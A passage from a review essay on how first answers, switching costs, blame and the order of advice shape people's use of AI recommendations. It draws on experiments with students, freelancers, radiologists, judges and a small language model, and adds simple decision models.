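Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel take another result from the calorie experiments as evidence against commitment. In Study 3, students estimated the calories in an unnamed food from five other people's estimates, then learned what the food was and could revise. They changed about 80 percent of their first estimates, and the researchers reason that people who wanted to be consistent would have kept more. However, the students had hardly formed a view to be consistent with, because they made those estimates without knowing what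 the food was.

In Study 3, the order of advice and opinion also mattered. Students who learned the food's name later were off by 66.2 calories once they knew it, compared with 78.2 for students who had known it from the start. Showing the machine's advice first might reduce egocentric discounting in the same way, but it would also leave people more exposed to the machine's mistakes.

A single experiment could settle much of this by comparing people who can't form an opinion, people who see the case but record nothing, and people who record an answer. None of these researchers tested all three conditions together.

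### Hiding the first answer from a language model

Researchers can easily hide a language model's first answer from it, but they can't erase a person's memory of an answer they have just given. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, used this difference to isolate the effect of seeing one's own choice. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, to pick the latitude of a city from two options. In a second prompt, they gave it a made-up answer and accuracy rating, which they attributed to another model, and let it answer again. Some of these second prompts showed Gemma its own first answer, and others replaced that answer with "xx".

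Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 13.1 percent of cases when the first answer was shown and 32.5 percent when it was hidden. The question and advice were the same in both conditions, and Gemma could work out the answer again in both, so the difference came from showing the first answer. When the first answer was shown and the advice was blank, the final answer was always the same as the first.

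Part of the 32.5 percent reflects random variation between runs, because a model that isn't shown its first answer is answering again rather than revising it. Showing Gemma its first answer kept it consistent, even though that answer contained no new information about the city.

The experiment suggests that a recorded answer can produce resistance without any fear of losing face. But language models learn from human writing, so Gemma may have reproduced a human habit that has social causes. Unlike the people in these experiments, Gemma also gave contradicting advice more weight than the adviser's stated accuracy justified, whereas people usually give it less.

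### Less sensitivity to later evidence

An alternative suggestion often leads people to re-examine the evidence, as when the radiologist looks again at the X-ray. A second look helps only if they can still learn from it, and several experiments suggest that making a choice reduces people's response to the information that follows.

Bronfman and colleagues (2015), in *Decisions reduce sensitivity to subsequent information*, tested how making a choice affects people's use of later evidence. In a number task, people saw eight numbers, said whether the average was above or below 50, saw eight more, and estimated the average of all 16. The later numbers influenced their estimates less, and the estimates were worse, than on trials where they didn't have to choose halfway through. In a visual task, choosing made people less likely to revise their decision.

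The researchers considered two ways a choice could distort the final estimate. Suppose the first eight numbers average 54 and the next eight average 42, so the correct answer is 48. A person who has chosen "above 50" might add a fixed amount to the estimate, say one point, and answer 49. The error would be one point whatever the later numbers were. Alternatively, the person might count the later numbers at only 80 percent of their distance from 50 and answer 48.8. This error would grow the further the later numbers were from 50. In computer modelling, this loss of sensitivity explained the data better than a fixed shift.

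*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* confirmed the effect with numbers and also found it with moving dots. On the comparison trials, people pressed a button halfway through without making a choice, so the interruption alone doesn't explain the result.

People discount later evidence less when it agrees with their choice. In *Confirmation Bias through Selective Overweighting of Choice-Consistent Evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018) showed ten people two clouds of moving dots, one after the other. After the first cloud, they said whether it was moving clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference line. After the second, they estimated the average direction of both. The second cloud influenced their estimates more when it agreed with their choice than when it contradicted it. This bias depended more on what people had chosen than on the first cloud's actual direction.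 The researchers found the same pattern in a reanalysis of data from 21 people in the number task.

*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (2025) describes measurements of brain activity during a similar task. The researchers found no sign that the brain registered contradicting evidence less precisely, but people used it less in their later judgments.

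People are also selective about where they look. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants who could decide what to look at sampled more of the evidence for the option they had already chosen. This affected their next choice only when they controlled what they saw. A radiologist who goes back to the X-ray on her own may therefore spend most of her time on the areas that led her to write "no collapse". The software's outline might counteract this by directing her to the disputed area.

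These tasks involved simple signals that lasted seconds, and none involved advice. But they show that people can underweight contradicting evidence even when they have no adviser to distrust and little reason to care about dots or numbers. They also suggest that a conflict with their own answer does not reliably make people examine the evidence more openly.

### Effort already spent

Someone who has worked hard on an answer may not want to give it up. Economists call it the sunk-cost fallacy when people stay with a plan because of what they have already put into it, even though they can't get that back either way.

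Ronayne and Sgroi (2018), in *When Good Advice is Ignored*, tested this in an experiment with about 1,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants did one task that depended on skill and one that depended on luck, and their results determined their chance of winning a bonus. They could then replace their own responses with another participant's. The researchers told them how switching would change their chance of winning, so they did not have to judge the quality of the advice themselves.

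Fewer than 3 percent of participants accepted an exchange that would have hurt them, but about 25 percent turned down one that would have helped. Participants knew which set of responses was better, so neither overconfidence nor ignorance of the other person's reasons can explain these refusals. The experiment is some of the clearest evidence that people may reject advice even when they know it is good.

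There is weaker evidence that people keep their first choice because of the effort they spent on it. Ronayne and Sgroi gave participants a questionnaire on how prone they were to the sunk-cost fallacy. They estimate that the least prone accepted good advice more often than the most prone, by 21 percentage points in the luck task and 16 in the skill task. A separate measure of general stubbornness did not predict whether people accepted advice. But the researchers didn't vary how much effort people put in, so some other trait could explain the link. The gap was also at least as large in the luck task, which is odd because people presumably had less mental work to protect there.

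Some of the refusals may have come from envy of the adviser. Participants were about 5.5 percentage points less likely to accept good advice when the adviser had received $100 instead of 50 cents. They also accepted it less often when the adviser had done better through skill rather than luck. Such envy may matter less when the adviser is software.

### Regret after switching

About three out of four students believe that changing an answer on a multiple-choice test will probably lower their score. In *Counterfactual thinking and the first instinct fallacy*, Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) explain why this belief survives although almost all the research contradicts it. In a later account of the work, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues report that 1,561 psychology students made 3,291 changes on a midterm exam. Of these, 51 percent corrected a wrong answer, 25 percent replaced a right answer with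 a wrong one, and 23 percent replaced one wrong answer with another. The net gain was roughly 850 right answers, or about half a question per student.

These figures don't show that students should change more answers, because students mostly change the ones they have come to doubt, and the answers they left alone may have been better. A further experiment partly addresses this problem. Participants completed part of a standardised test, and when they were unsure, they could mark two answers and then say which had been their first instinct. They were more likely to be wrong when they stuck with that instinct than when they switched.

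The researchers attribute the belief that sticking with a first answer is better to regret. Changing a right answer to a wrong one feels worse than keeping a wrong one, because the person had the right answer and gave it up, so people remember bad switches better. When participants watched a mock game show in which sticking and switching led to the same number of right answers, they remembered sticking as the more successful strategy.

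The researchers claim that people keep their answers because they remember past regrets and infer from them that switching doesn't work, rather than because they expect to regret a switch. If so, accurate feedback might correct this mistaken belief. A study described in The Conversation's *Should you rely on first instincts when answering a multiple choice exam* suggests that the correction isn't automatic, since students still trusted their first instincts even when most of their own revisions had been successful.

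Changing one's mind may also be unpleasant in itself. In *Revisions and Regret*, Kirkebøen, Vasaasen and Teigen (2013) propose that people regret a decision more strongly if they changed it. According to the University of Oslo's *The cost of changing your mind*, they found in experiments with games that changing had an emotional downside even when it turned out well. If people anticipate that feeling, they have a real reason not to switch, and better feedback about accuracy wouldn't remove it.

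Advice from a machine could make people regret keeping a wrong answer more than switching to one. Students revising an exam have only themselves to blame for a bad switch, whereas a radiologist who adopts a wrong finding from software can partly blame the software. If she keeps a wrong finding after the software has shown her the right one, she may regret ignoring the advice. We can't tell from the exam studies which regret would be stronger.

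### How a change looks to others

People may also keep an answer because changing it makes them look incompetent. In Falk and Zimmermann's mathematical model of this idea, capable people always know which option is right. Everyone else gets an imperfect hint each time, and a later hint can contradict an earlier one. Since capable people never need to change their answer, an observer who sees someone change concludes that the person is less capable.

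Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the person and a reputation for being less capable costs *β*. A share *α* of people are capable, and the person now believes that the first choice is right with probability *p*. If everyone keeps their first choice, an observer learns nothing from it and still thinks the person is less capable with probability 1 − *α*. Then:

value of keeping = p − β(1 − α)

value of switching = (1 − p) − β

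Keeping is at least as good as switching when *αβ* ≥ 1 − 2*p*. Suppose a radiologist disagrees with the software and, as in the earlier calculation, the odds are 2.4 to 1 in its favour. Her chance of being right, *p*, is then about 29 percent. If half of all radiologists are capable, she will keep her finding whenever *β* is at least 0.83, even though she knows she is probably wrong.

The model assumes that observers see any change of mind as weakness. Falk and Zimmermann note that refusing to change can look rigid or even stupid when circumstances have clearly changed. A supervisor who knows how accurate the software is might likewise think this of a radiologist who never switches.

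Another of their experiments shows that observers do reward consistency. Sixty-four participants estimated how often the letter "e" appeared in two texts, knowing that the number was the same in both. Another 32 participants saw only how far apart each of two estimators' answers were. They each chose one estimator for a further task and earned money if that person did well, and 75 percent picked the more consistent one.

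The estimators competing to be chosen anticipated this, and their two answers differed by 17.3 on average, compared with 53.8 in a group that nobody was choosing from. In the second group, more consistent people were also more accurate, so consistency was a reasonable sign of ability. The connection disappeared among the competing estimators, because even an inaccurate estimator can give the same number twice.

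Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the wish to appear consistent from the wish to be consistent. Some students made a private commitment by writing their judgments on unsigned sheets that they later threw away. Others made a public commitment by signing their sheets and handing them to the experimenter. The table shows the average number of times, out of 24, that students followed the group's wrong answer.

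| Setting | Wrote nothing | Private commitment | Public commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 | 1.67 | 2.52 |
| Anonymous, answering by button | 5.92 | 1.37 | 1.38 |

Both kinds of commitment greatly reduced conformity, and public commitment was no more effective. This suggests the wish to be consistent in one's own eyes is enough, as Falk and Zimmermann later argued. Deutsch and Gerard suspected instead that students treated the unsigned sheets as if someone might see them. The group was wrong on all of these trials, so the table shows only the benefit of resisting it. If the group had usually been right, the same commitment could have led the students to give more wrong answers.

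The best evidence on appearances in AI-assisted work comes from Almog (2025), *Barriers to AI Adoption*. He hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help decide which 30 percent got an offer to repeat the job at double pay. The evaluator saw every worker's final accuracy and, for some workers, also saw how often they had changed their answer after seeing the recommendation.

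Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5 percent of cases when their switches were private and 26.2 percent when they were visible. Their accuracy was also lower when switches were visible, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent. Workers whose switches were visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also followed good advice less often, and were no better at telling it from bad advice.

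This happened even though Almog had told the workers that the evaluator would judge them on their expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task. Telling them the evaluator knew their strong track record didn't help either. To find out what they feared, he let them choose a trait to highlight in the public feedback on their profile. The share who chose "confidence in their judgment" more than doubled when the feedback would also mention their use of AI.

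Their fear had some basis. Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, and paid them according to their eventual partner's accuracy. On average, they marked a person down slightly more for adopting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. These raters penalised switching even though they could see accuracy directly, whereas the people who chose between letter counters could judge only by consistency.

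The finding complicates decide-first designs, because the software stores both answers, which makes every switch easy to count. An employer who reviews first answers to catch placeholder answers may discourage staff from switching when they should. Keeping individual switch rates out of performance reviews might make this less likely.

### Knowing that the answer can change

In a decide-first design, people know that advice is coming and that they can still revise their first answer. They might therefore be more willing to change it than the pea estimators, who believed they had finished.

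Psychologists have tested whether expecting advice changes how much weight people give it, using estimates of the carbon footprint of consumer products. They told some participants in advance that they would see another person's estimate and could revise their own, and let the others believe that their first estimates were final. In an experiment with 200 people, those who expected advice gave it 1 percentage point less weight than the others did (95 percent confidence interval for the difference −6.3 to +4.3). In another with 292 people, they gave it 1.6 points less weight (−6.1 to +2.8). In a third experiment, the psychologists told 119 people before each estimate that advice was either 80 or 20 percent likely. Participants gave advice 4.6 points more weight when they had thought it likely, but their accuracy improved no more than when they had thought it unlikely.

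Expecting advice therefore seems to make little difference. One unplanned finding suggests that discomfort plays some part when people believe they have finished. About half of the participants in the 200-person experiment filled in a short questionnaire about their feelings before they revised. This raised the weight they gave the advice by about 13 points if they hadn't expected any, but had practically no effect if they had.

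People may feel less committed to a first choice when the record of it is less permanent. Deutsch and Gerard gave some students a toy writing pad that clears when the user lifts its plastic cover. The students wrote down each judgment, heard the group's answers, gave their own, and then erased what they had written. They followed the group less often than students who wrote nothing, but more often than students who signed their sheets. The erased notes were both temporary and certain to stay private, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two weakened the students' commitment.

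Even a hypothetical answer can influence a later decision. In an experiment with 64 people, Falk and Zimmermann asked half of them in a survey how much of 15 euros they would give to charity. The average answer was 4.27 euros. Later, everyone received 15 euros and could donate any part of it. Those who had answered the question gave 5.38 euros on average, and the others gave 7.63. Almost two thirds of those who had answered gave exactly the amount they had named, although nobody had reminded them of it. Labeling a first entry "provisional" therefore probably won't, by itself, make people much more willing to change it.

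## What a switching cost does to the final decision

Effort, regret and loss of face all make people less willing to switch from a first choice than the chance of being right would justify. A small model can therefore treat them as a single switching cost and show how that cost affects the final decision when the person decides first and when the machine's answer comes first. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are assumptions.

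### A model with one cost

The model starts from the earlier calculation of when to switch, with two possible answers and independent errors. If the person is right with probability *h* and believes that the machine is right with probability *m*, then when they disagree:

odds that the machine is right = m(1 − h) / [h(1 − m)]

Without a switching cost, the person should switch whenever *m* is greater than *h*.

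Now let a right final answer be worth 1, a wrong one 0, and let a switch cost *c*. If *q* is the probability that the machine is right, given that the two disagree, then keeping the first answer is worth 1 − *q* and switching is worth *q* − *c*. The person switches only if:

odds that the machine is right > (1 + c) / (1 − c)

If *c* is 0.3, the odds must be better than 1.86 to 1, so the machine has to be more than 65 percent likely to be right. Falk and Zimmermann's model of reputation fits the same formula, with their *αβ* in place of *c*.

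In a machine-first design, the machine's answer is the default, and the person may dislike overruling it as much as changing their own first choice. If the same switching cost applies, the person overrules the machine only when the odds in its favour fall below (1 − *c*) / (1 + *c*), or 0.54 to 1.

| With a cost of 0.3 | Machine believed 80% accurate | Machine believed 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
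| With no cost, the person should switch if *h* is below | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Deciding first, the person switches only if *h* is below | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| With the machine first, the person overrules only if *h* is above | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Most accuracy lost by deciding first | 12 points | 4 points |
| Most accuracy lost with the machine first | 8 points | 2 points |

With the 80 percent machine, people who are 68 to 88 percent accurate on their own keep whichever answer came first. If they decide before seeing the advice, those below 80 percent underrely on the machine, because they keep their own answer although the machine is more accurate. Those above 80 percent overrely on the machine if they see its answer first, because they accept it although they are more accurate. The order makes no difference for people below 68 percent or above 88 percent.

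A radiologist might be right on 75 of 100 X-rays and use software that is right on 80. They disagree on 35, and the software is right on 20 of those. Switching every time would give her 80 right answers, but that gain is too small to outweigh the switching cost, so she keeps her own answers and stays at 75. If a colleague who is right on 85 of 100 sees the software's answers first, he never finds it worthwhile to overrule them, and he drops to 80.

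In both examples, the final score equals either the person's accuracy or the machine's, because *h* is the same for every X-ray. To beat both, people need to know which cases they find hard. Suppose a radiologist is 60 percent accurate on half of her cases and 90 percent accurate on the rest. If she takes the software's answer on the hard cases and keeps her own on the easy ones, she scores 85 percent, compared with 75 alone and 80 for the software. A switching cost of 0.3 doesn't lower her score, because 60 and 90 percent both lie outside the range where the order matters.

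The range also depends on the stakes. If being right is worth £100 and switching feels as bad as losing £30, then *c* is 0.3. If being right is worth £1,000 and switching still feels as bad as losing £30, *c* falls to 0.03, and the order matters only between 0.79 and 0.81. That would make the problem small in important decisions, unless switching feels worse as the stakes rise, as it may well do when it involves losing face.

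The model makes no clear prediction for a concurrent design. Some people form an opinion before they read the advice and others do not, so the default could be the person's own answer or the machine's.

### People who overrate the machine

So far, we have assumed that the person is right about how accurate the machine is. If they overestimate its accuracy, a switching cost can improve their decisions. Participants in the experiment that Collins criticised believed that a 60 percent accurate model was 85 percent accurate. With that belief and no switching cost, they should have switched whenever *h* was below 0.85. A cost of 0.3 lowers the cut-off to 0.75, so a person who is 80 percent accurate keeps their own answers and stays at 80 percent instead of adopting the model's and falling to 60.

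The benefit depends on who goes first. If the machine does, the same cost makes the person follow the machine for any *h* up to 0.91, which adds to the harm. The cost also hurts people who decide first and underrate the machine. Someone who is 70 percent accurate and thinks a 90 percent accurate machine is only 80 percent accurate would still switch to its answers without a switching cost. With a cost of 0.3, that person keeps their own answers and misses a gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy.

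A switching cost works like a fixed reduction in the weight a person gives the machine's advice. That reduction matches the person's excess trust only by chance, whereas accurate information about the machine would correct their belief about how reliable it is.

### Errors that go together

The same cases are often hard for both people and machines, so their errors are rarely independent. Suppose the person is right on 70 of 100 cases and the machine on 80. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 6 cases and disagree on 38. The machine is right on 24 of those 38 and the person on 14, so the odds favor the machine by 1.7 to 1, and with a switching cost of 0.3 the person doesn't switch. If they are instead both wrong on 15 cases, they disagree on only 20. The machine is right on 15 of those and the person on 5, which raises the odds to 3 to 1 and makes switching worthwhile.

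Overlapping errors thus make disagreements rarer but more informative, and the order of advice and first choice matters over a narrower range. Someone who assumes the errors are independent would underestimate the odds that the machine is right when they disagree, and would keep an answer they should give up. Neither order corrects the 15 shared errors, because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

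The machine's average accuracy can also mislead when a case is hard for both the person and the machine. A radiologist may be only 60 percent sure of her finding because an image is blurred, and the blur may also reduce the software's accuracy from 80 to 55 percent. If she used the average accuracy, she would calculate odds of 2.7 to 1 in the software's favour and switch. The correct odds are about 0.8 to 1, so she should keep her finding.

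### People who misjudge themselves

The model also assumes that people know how likely they are to be right. In *The Value of AI Advice*, Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) simulated a heart specialist who misjudges this. The specialist diagnoses 90 percent of men correctly but only 60 percent of women, and feels 97.5 percent confident about everyone. With a switching cost of 0.3, someone this confident would overrule even a machine that is right 95 percent of the time, whether its advice came before or after their own diagnosis.

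Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang's *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) compared three kinds of simulated decision-maker. The first accepted advice on cases where they were weak and rejected it where they were strong, the second mostly did so, and the third did the reverse. The table gives the share of wrong final decisions in a task based on loan data, for an advisor that gave advice on every case and one that learned when to withhold it.

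| How the person treats advice | Wrong alone | Wrong with advice on every case | Wrong with selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it where weak | 22.9% | 10.0% | 11.1% |
| Mostly accepts it where weak | 22.9% | 24.1% | 21.1% |
| Accepts it where strong | 22.0% | 41.2% | 22.0% |

Giving advice on every case more than halved the errors of people who knew their weaknesses, but nearly doubled the errors of people who mistook their weaknesses for strengths and vice versa. The selective advisor avoided that harm, but in these runs the researchers gave it perfect knowledge of which advice each person would accept. Real software would have to estimate this.

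### A machine's recommendation as the default

Economists have studied in more detail what happens when the machine's advice comes first. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model a person who learns from a recommendation but also finds it costly to go against it. Their main example is a judge deciding whether to jail or release a defendant before trial.

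Suppose jailing someone who would have caused no trouble costs 1, and releasing someone who commits a crime or fails to appear costs 3. A judge who weighs only these costs releases a defendant when the risk is at most 1 / (1 + 3), or 25 percent. Suppose the software then recommends jail, and the judge expects an extra cost of 3, such as public criticism, if a release against that recommendation goes wrong. The limit falls to 1 / (1 + 3 + 3), or about 14 percent. Even after taking account of the information in the recommendation, the judge jails defendants with a risk between 14 and 25 percent because releasing them would mean going against it.

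Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, can create the extra cost even without critics. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same behaviour from it. A judge who compares every result with what the recommended action would have brought, and counts losses double, arrives at exactly the 14 percent limit.

Their judge incurs the extra cost only after a mistake. In a variant, the person incurs it for every deviation from the advice, even one that turns out well. If both kinds of error are equally costly, this variant gives the same cut-off for overruling a machine as the switching-cost model. It also implies that if the cost is high enough, a person will follow advice they know to be wrong.

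McLaughlin and Spiess show that if overruling one recommendation carries an extra cost, the software should give that recommendation less often. When the cost applies to overruling "jail", it distorts the judge's decision each time the software recommends jail. Recommending release in some borderline cases makes the software's advice slightly less informative but leaves more decisions undistorted. The proof covers small extra costs and assumes that the judge's and the software's private information are independent, given what they both know. The judge must also understand how the software chooses its recommendations, since "jail" now indicates a higher risk than before.

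Another remedy is to have the machine display a neutral "don't know". If the person can then choose either option at no extra cost, there is always a rule for using the neutral message that does at least as well as the person alone and the machine alone. When software displays a risk score instead of a recommendation, hiding scores in the middle of the range can also help, even though it removes information. For a person without the extra cost, hiding those scores could only do harm.

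The switching cost can help the designer when the judge and the designer disagree about how serious each error is, because greater adherence can bring decisions closer to what the designer wants. Similarly, when people overrate the machine, one distortion partly cancels another.

These remedies don't carry over directly to a decide-first design, because the default there is the person's own answer. The software can't set that default and can only contradict it or leave it unchallenged.

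### Blame for following the machine

McLaughlin and Spiess assume that people fear blame for overruling a machine. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, consider blame for following one. In their example, a missed cancer costs a clinic 10 units, and another 30 if a review finds that the doctor would have caught it without AI. They assume that reviewers discover 80 percent of such cases, but only 1 percent of the cases where AI led the doctor to a cancer she would have missed.

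With these invented figures, AI raises the average value of a diagnosis for the clinic from 0.18 to 0.40. Subtracting the expected blame lowers that to 0.15, so the clinic is better off without AI even though patients would benefit from it. In many of the simulations, the result gets worse when the doctor and AI disagree more often, although they can correct each other only when they disagree.

Lehner and Yeo get much better results when the doctor diagnoses each patient first and consults the AI only if she is unsure. But they also halve the blame for a miss in that simulation, reasoning that a doctor who asked for a second opinion can more easily defend herself, so the order doesn't explain all of the improvement. Their assumption may also be too generous, because a decide-first system stores the doctor's original answer. If she recorded "cancer" and then switched to "no cancer", a reviewer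 could see what she would have decided alone.

The switching cost depends partly on what a hospital blames doctors for. If it investigates them for ignoring the software, the switching cost falls, and keeping the first answer may even become riskier than switching. The switching cost rises if the hospital investigates doctors for abandoning a correct diagnosis.

### Effort before there is an answer

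In the switching-cost model, the person has already worked out an answer. When the machine goes first, people can save themselves that work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that accepting the machine's answer can then be rational even for someone more accurate than the machine. The person accepts it without solving the problem if:

m ≥ h − (cost of effort / gap in payoff between right and wrong)

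If avoiding the effort of working out an answer is worth a tenth of the difference in value between a right and a wrong answer, a person who would be right 88 percent of the time accepts the answer of a machine that is right 80 percent of the time, because the extra 8 points of accuracy aren't worth the work. This person knows both accuracies and reasons correctly, so better information would not change the decision.

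Deciding first removes one reason for overreliance, which is that agreeing with the machine saves people the effort of solving the problem themselves. This holds only if they really solve it before seeing the advice, since someone who enters a placeholder answer can still avoid the work by agreeing. The effort of solving it may also make people reluctant to change their answer, so that it favours their first choice instead of the machine's advice.

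*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea that people weigh effort against reward. Across five studies, 731 participants looked for maze exits with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, participants who also saw an explanation overrelied as much as those who saw only the AI's answer. On harder mazes, the explanation reduced overreliance, because checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to check helped more, and overreliance also fell when a correct answer paid more.

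These results support the general claim that costs and rewards affect reliance. But Vasconcelos and colleagues varied the effort of checking advice, not the discomfort of giving up an answer, so their studies don't show how large a switching cost is.

Holstein and colleagues tried to offset the effort with money. They asked 180 people to classify 30 distorted images and showed them how confident the AI was. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The other two earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a bonus for correctly classifying an image themselves. One group could earn a 3-pence bonus on any image, while the other could earn a 6-pence bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low. The bonus limited to low-confidence images reduced overreliance and improved results. The bonus available on every image led people to pursue the reward at the expense of accuracy, presumably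 because it also paid them to work alone on images the AI handled better.

### A cost for every contradiction

Wolczynski and colleagues model a different cost in a decide-first design. Each time the advice contradicts a person's decision, dealing with the contradiction takes time and effort, whether or not the person switches. A radiologist who rereads an X-ray because the software disagrees has used that time even if she keeps her finding.

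Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, a contradiction costs *k*, and the person accepts contradicting advice with probability *a*. The software should then speak up only if:

a(2q − 1) > k

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.1. This *k* means that ten contradictions are worthwhile if they correct one decision overall. If the person is 60 percent accurate and the software 80 percent, *q* is 0.73 and the expected gain is 0.23. This is more than *k*, so the software should give its advice. If the person is 75 percent accurate, *q* is 0.57 and the gain is only 0.07, so the software should withhold its advice even though it is more likely to be right. If *k* is 1, the software should never contradict anyone.

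A switching cost makes this worse. It lowers *a*, so people reject more good advice but still spend time considering it.

Wolczynski and colleagues compared this kind of selective advisor with software that always gives its most accurate answer. In one simulation based on heart disease data, the person was 83 percent accurate and the software 78 percent. The software that always advised made the combined result worse, even when there was no penalty for contradicting the person. The selective advisor, built from the same type of model, improved the result when the penalty was small and otherwise usually gave no advice. The people in these simulations were also artificial, with behaviour based on earlier experiments.

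### AI first or specialist first

*Using AI as Gatekeeper or Second Opinion* (Dai and Singh, 2024) compares the two orders for whole groups of patients. In the AI-first pathway, AI screens everyone, and only patients with a positive result see a specialist. In the specialist-first pathway, every patient sees the specialist, who then consults the AI. The specialist makes the final diagnosis for everyone they see.

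Dai and Singh assume that when the two diagnoses conflict, the first one serves as an anchor. They give each diagnosis a "strength" based on how common the disease is and how often the specialist and the AI make each kind of error. If the later diagnosis is stronger, the specialist always adopts it. If it is weaker, the specialist adopts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two strengths.

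Suppose 30 percent of patients have the disease, the specialist misses 23 percent of sick patients, and the AI wrongly flags 38 percent of healthy ones. For one patient, the AI's diagnosis is "disease" and the specialist's is "no disease". The strength of the AI's diagnosis is 0.30 × 0.23 = 0.069, and the strength of the specialist's is 0.70 × 0.38 = 0.266. If the AI's diagnosis came first, the specialist's stronger one always replaces it, and the final answer is "no disease". If the specialist's diagnosis came first, the AI's replaces it with probability 0.069 / 0.266, or 26 percent.

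Under Dai and Singh's rule, a specialist is always more likely to adopt the AI's diagnosis when it comes second. If it is twice as strong as the specialist's own, for example, the specialist adopts it every time when it comes second and half the time when it comes first. A switching cost would have the opposite effect, making specialists who decide first adopt the AI's diagnosis less often, as the veterinary radiologists did. Although Dai and Singh call their rule anchoring, it describes people who give extra weight to the latest opinion.

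The two pathways also differ in access to care, as well as in order. In the AI-first pathway, patients whom the AI wrongly clears never see the specialist, so some missed diagnoses there are not caused by reluctance to switch. Dai and Singh find that the specialist-first pathway misses no more disease than the AI-first one but causes at least as much unnecessary treatment. They therefore recommend AI first for low-risk patients and the specialist first for high-risk patients, if accuracy and cost meet certain conditions.

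They also find that using no AI is sometimes best for patients whose risk falls in between. In their example, where a missed diagnosis counts as three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, this applies when the risk is between 31 and 35 percent. A specialist who correctly combined their own diagnosis with the AI's could never do worse by seeing free advice, so the advantage of using no AI comes from the assumed rule for resolving conflicts between the two.

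In Dai and Singh's simulation, based on 210 patients tested for glaucoma, consulting AI after the specialist had made a first decision cut the expected cost of errors by 38 to 68 percent compared with using no AI. They assumed that specialists miss 40 percent of cases and the AI far fewer, and that a missed case is three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. When they treated the two errors as equally bad, consulting the AI first worked better than consulting it second.

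### First answers that change

These models treat the person's own judgment as fixed, but people may judge differently when they know a machine will check them. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compared tennis umpires' calls before and after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a ball-tracking system that can overturn them. After adjustment for differences between the periods, umpires initially called 49.0 percent of balls "in" with review, compared with 42.8 percent without it. They made fewer mistakes on close balls that had landed in, but the mix of errors near the line changed rather than errors simply becoming rarer.

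Hawk-Eye corrects umpires instead of advising them, so a decide-first design might not have the same effect. But if a radiologist marks more doubtful findings because she expects the software to catch her mistakes, her accuracy when working without it no longer gives the right value of *h*. A hospital would have to measure *h* from the first answers she records when she knows the software's advice will follow.

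## Showing the machine's answer only when it disagrees

In a disagreement-only display, the person records a tentative decision, the software compares it with its own answer, and a message appears only if the two differ. A radiologist who disagrees with her software on 30 of 100 X-rays would see 30 messages instead of 100, and would go straight on to the next patient after each of the other 70.

Messages that only report agreement take time to read and rarely change anything, and people who see many of them may stop reading the ones that report disagreement. Leaving out the agreement messages also means that people aren't prompted to change an answer that matches the machine's. She therefore keeps her correct answers on the 63 X-rays that she and the software both get right, but she also keeps her wrong answers on the 7 that both get wrong.

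Anyone who knows the rule can infer that the machine agrees when no message appears. The display therefore hides little information, apart from details such as whether the software was 55 or 99 percent sure. Seeing no message should make the radiologist more confident, because she is right on 75 percent of all X-rays but on 90 percent (63 of 70) of those where no message appears.

When no machine answer is shown, the person is less likely to be right if the two tend to be wrong on the same cases. In the earlier example, the person is right on 70 of 100 cases and the machine on 80. If their errors were independent, the person would be right in 90 percent of the cases where no machine answer is shown. If they were both wrong on 15 cases, that figure would be only 81 percent, so someone who assumed independence would be too confident in the person's answer.

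*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies the mistake of counting shared evidence twice, which economists call correlation neglect. A doctor who has already considered a test result may treat the machine's answer as fresh evidence, although the machine used the same result. In the paper's mathematical model, this mistake can make informative advice harmful. When the overlap in evidence is moderate, advice from a weak machine lowers the person's accuracy, and it is best to withhold the advice until the machine improves. When the overlap is high, either the person alone or the machine alone always does better than the person with advice.

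### Matching pairs of faces

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested the display with 86 people recruited online in Germany. Participants judged whether each of 120 pairs of photographs showed the same man or two different men. A face-recognition program was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs. Participants knew it could be wrong, but not how often.

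Each participant completed a block of 40 pairs without advice, a block with concurrent advice and a block with a disagreement-only display. The researchers varied the order of the blocks and rotated the face pairs so that each pair appeared in all three conditions. They told participants that a message in the disagreement-only block didn't necessarily mean their answer was wrong. After each message, participants answered again and rated their confidence.

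When the program's answer differed from theirs, participants switched to it 43.58 percent of the time. Their final accuracy was 93.17 percent, slightly above the program's. They did better in both blocks with advice than in the block without it, but the difference between the disagreement-only and concurrent blocks was not statistically significant.

The published percentages let us reconstruct how people reached that score. Their first answers in the disagreement-only block were right about 88 percent of the time, and a message appeared on about 15 percent of trials. The program was right on 64 percent of those trials, so people who always switched would have matched the program's overall accuracy of 92.5 percent. Participants did slightly better because they switched 59 percent of the time when the program was right and only 16 percent when it was wrong. The readers of hotel reviews, by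 contrast, had switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

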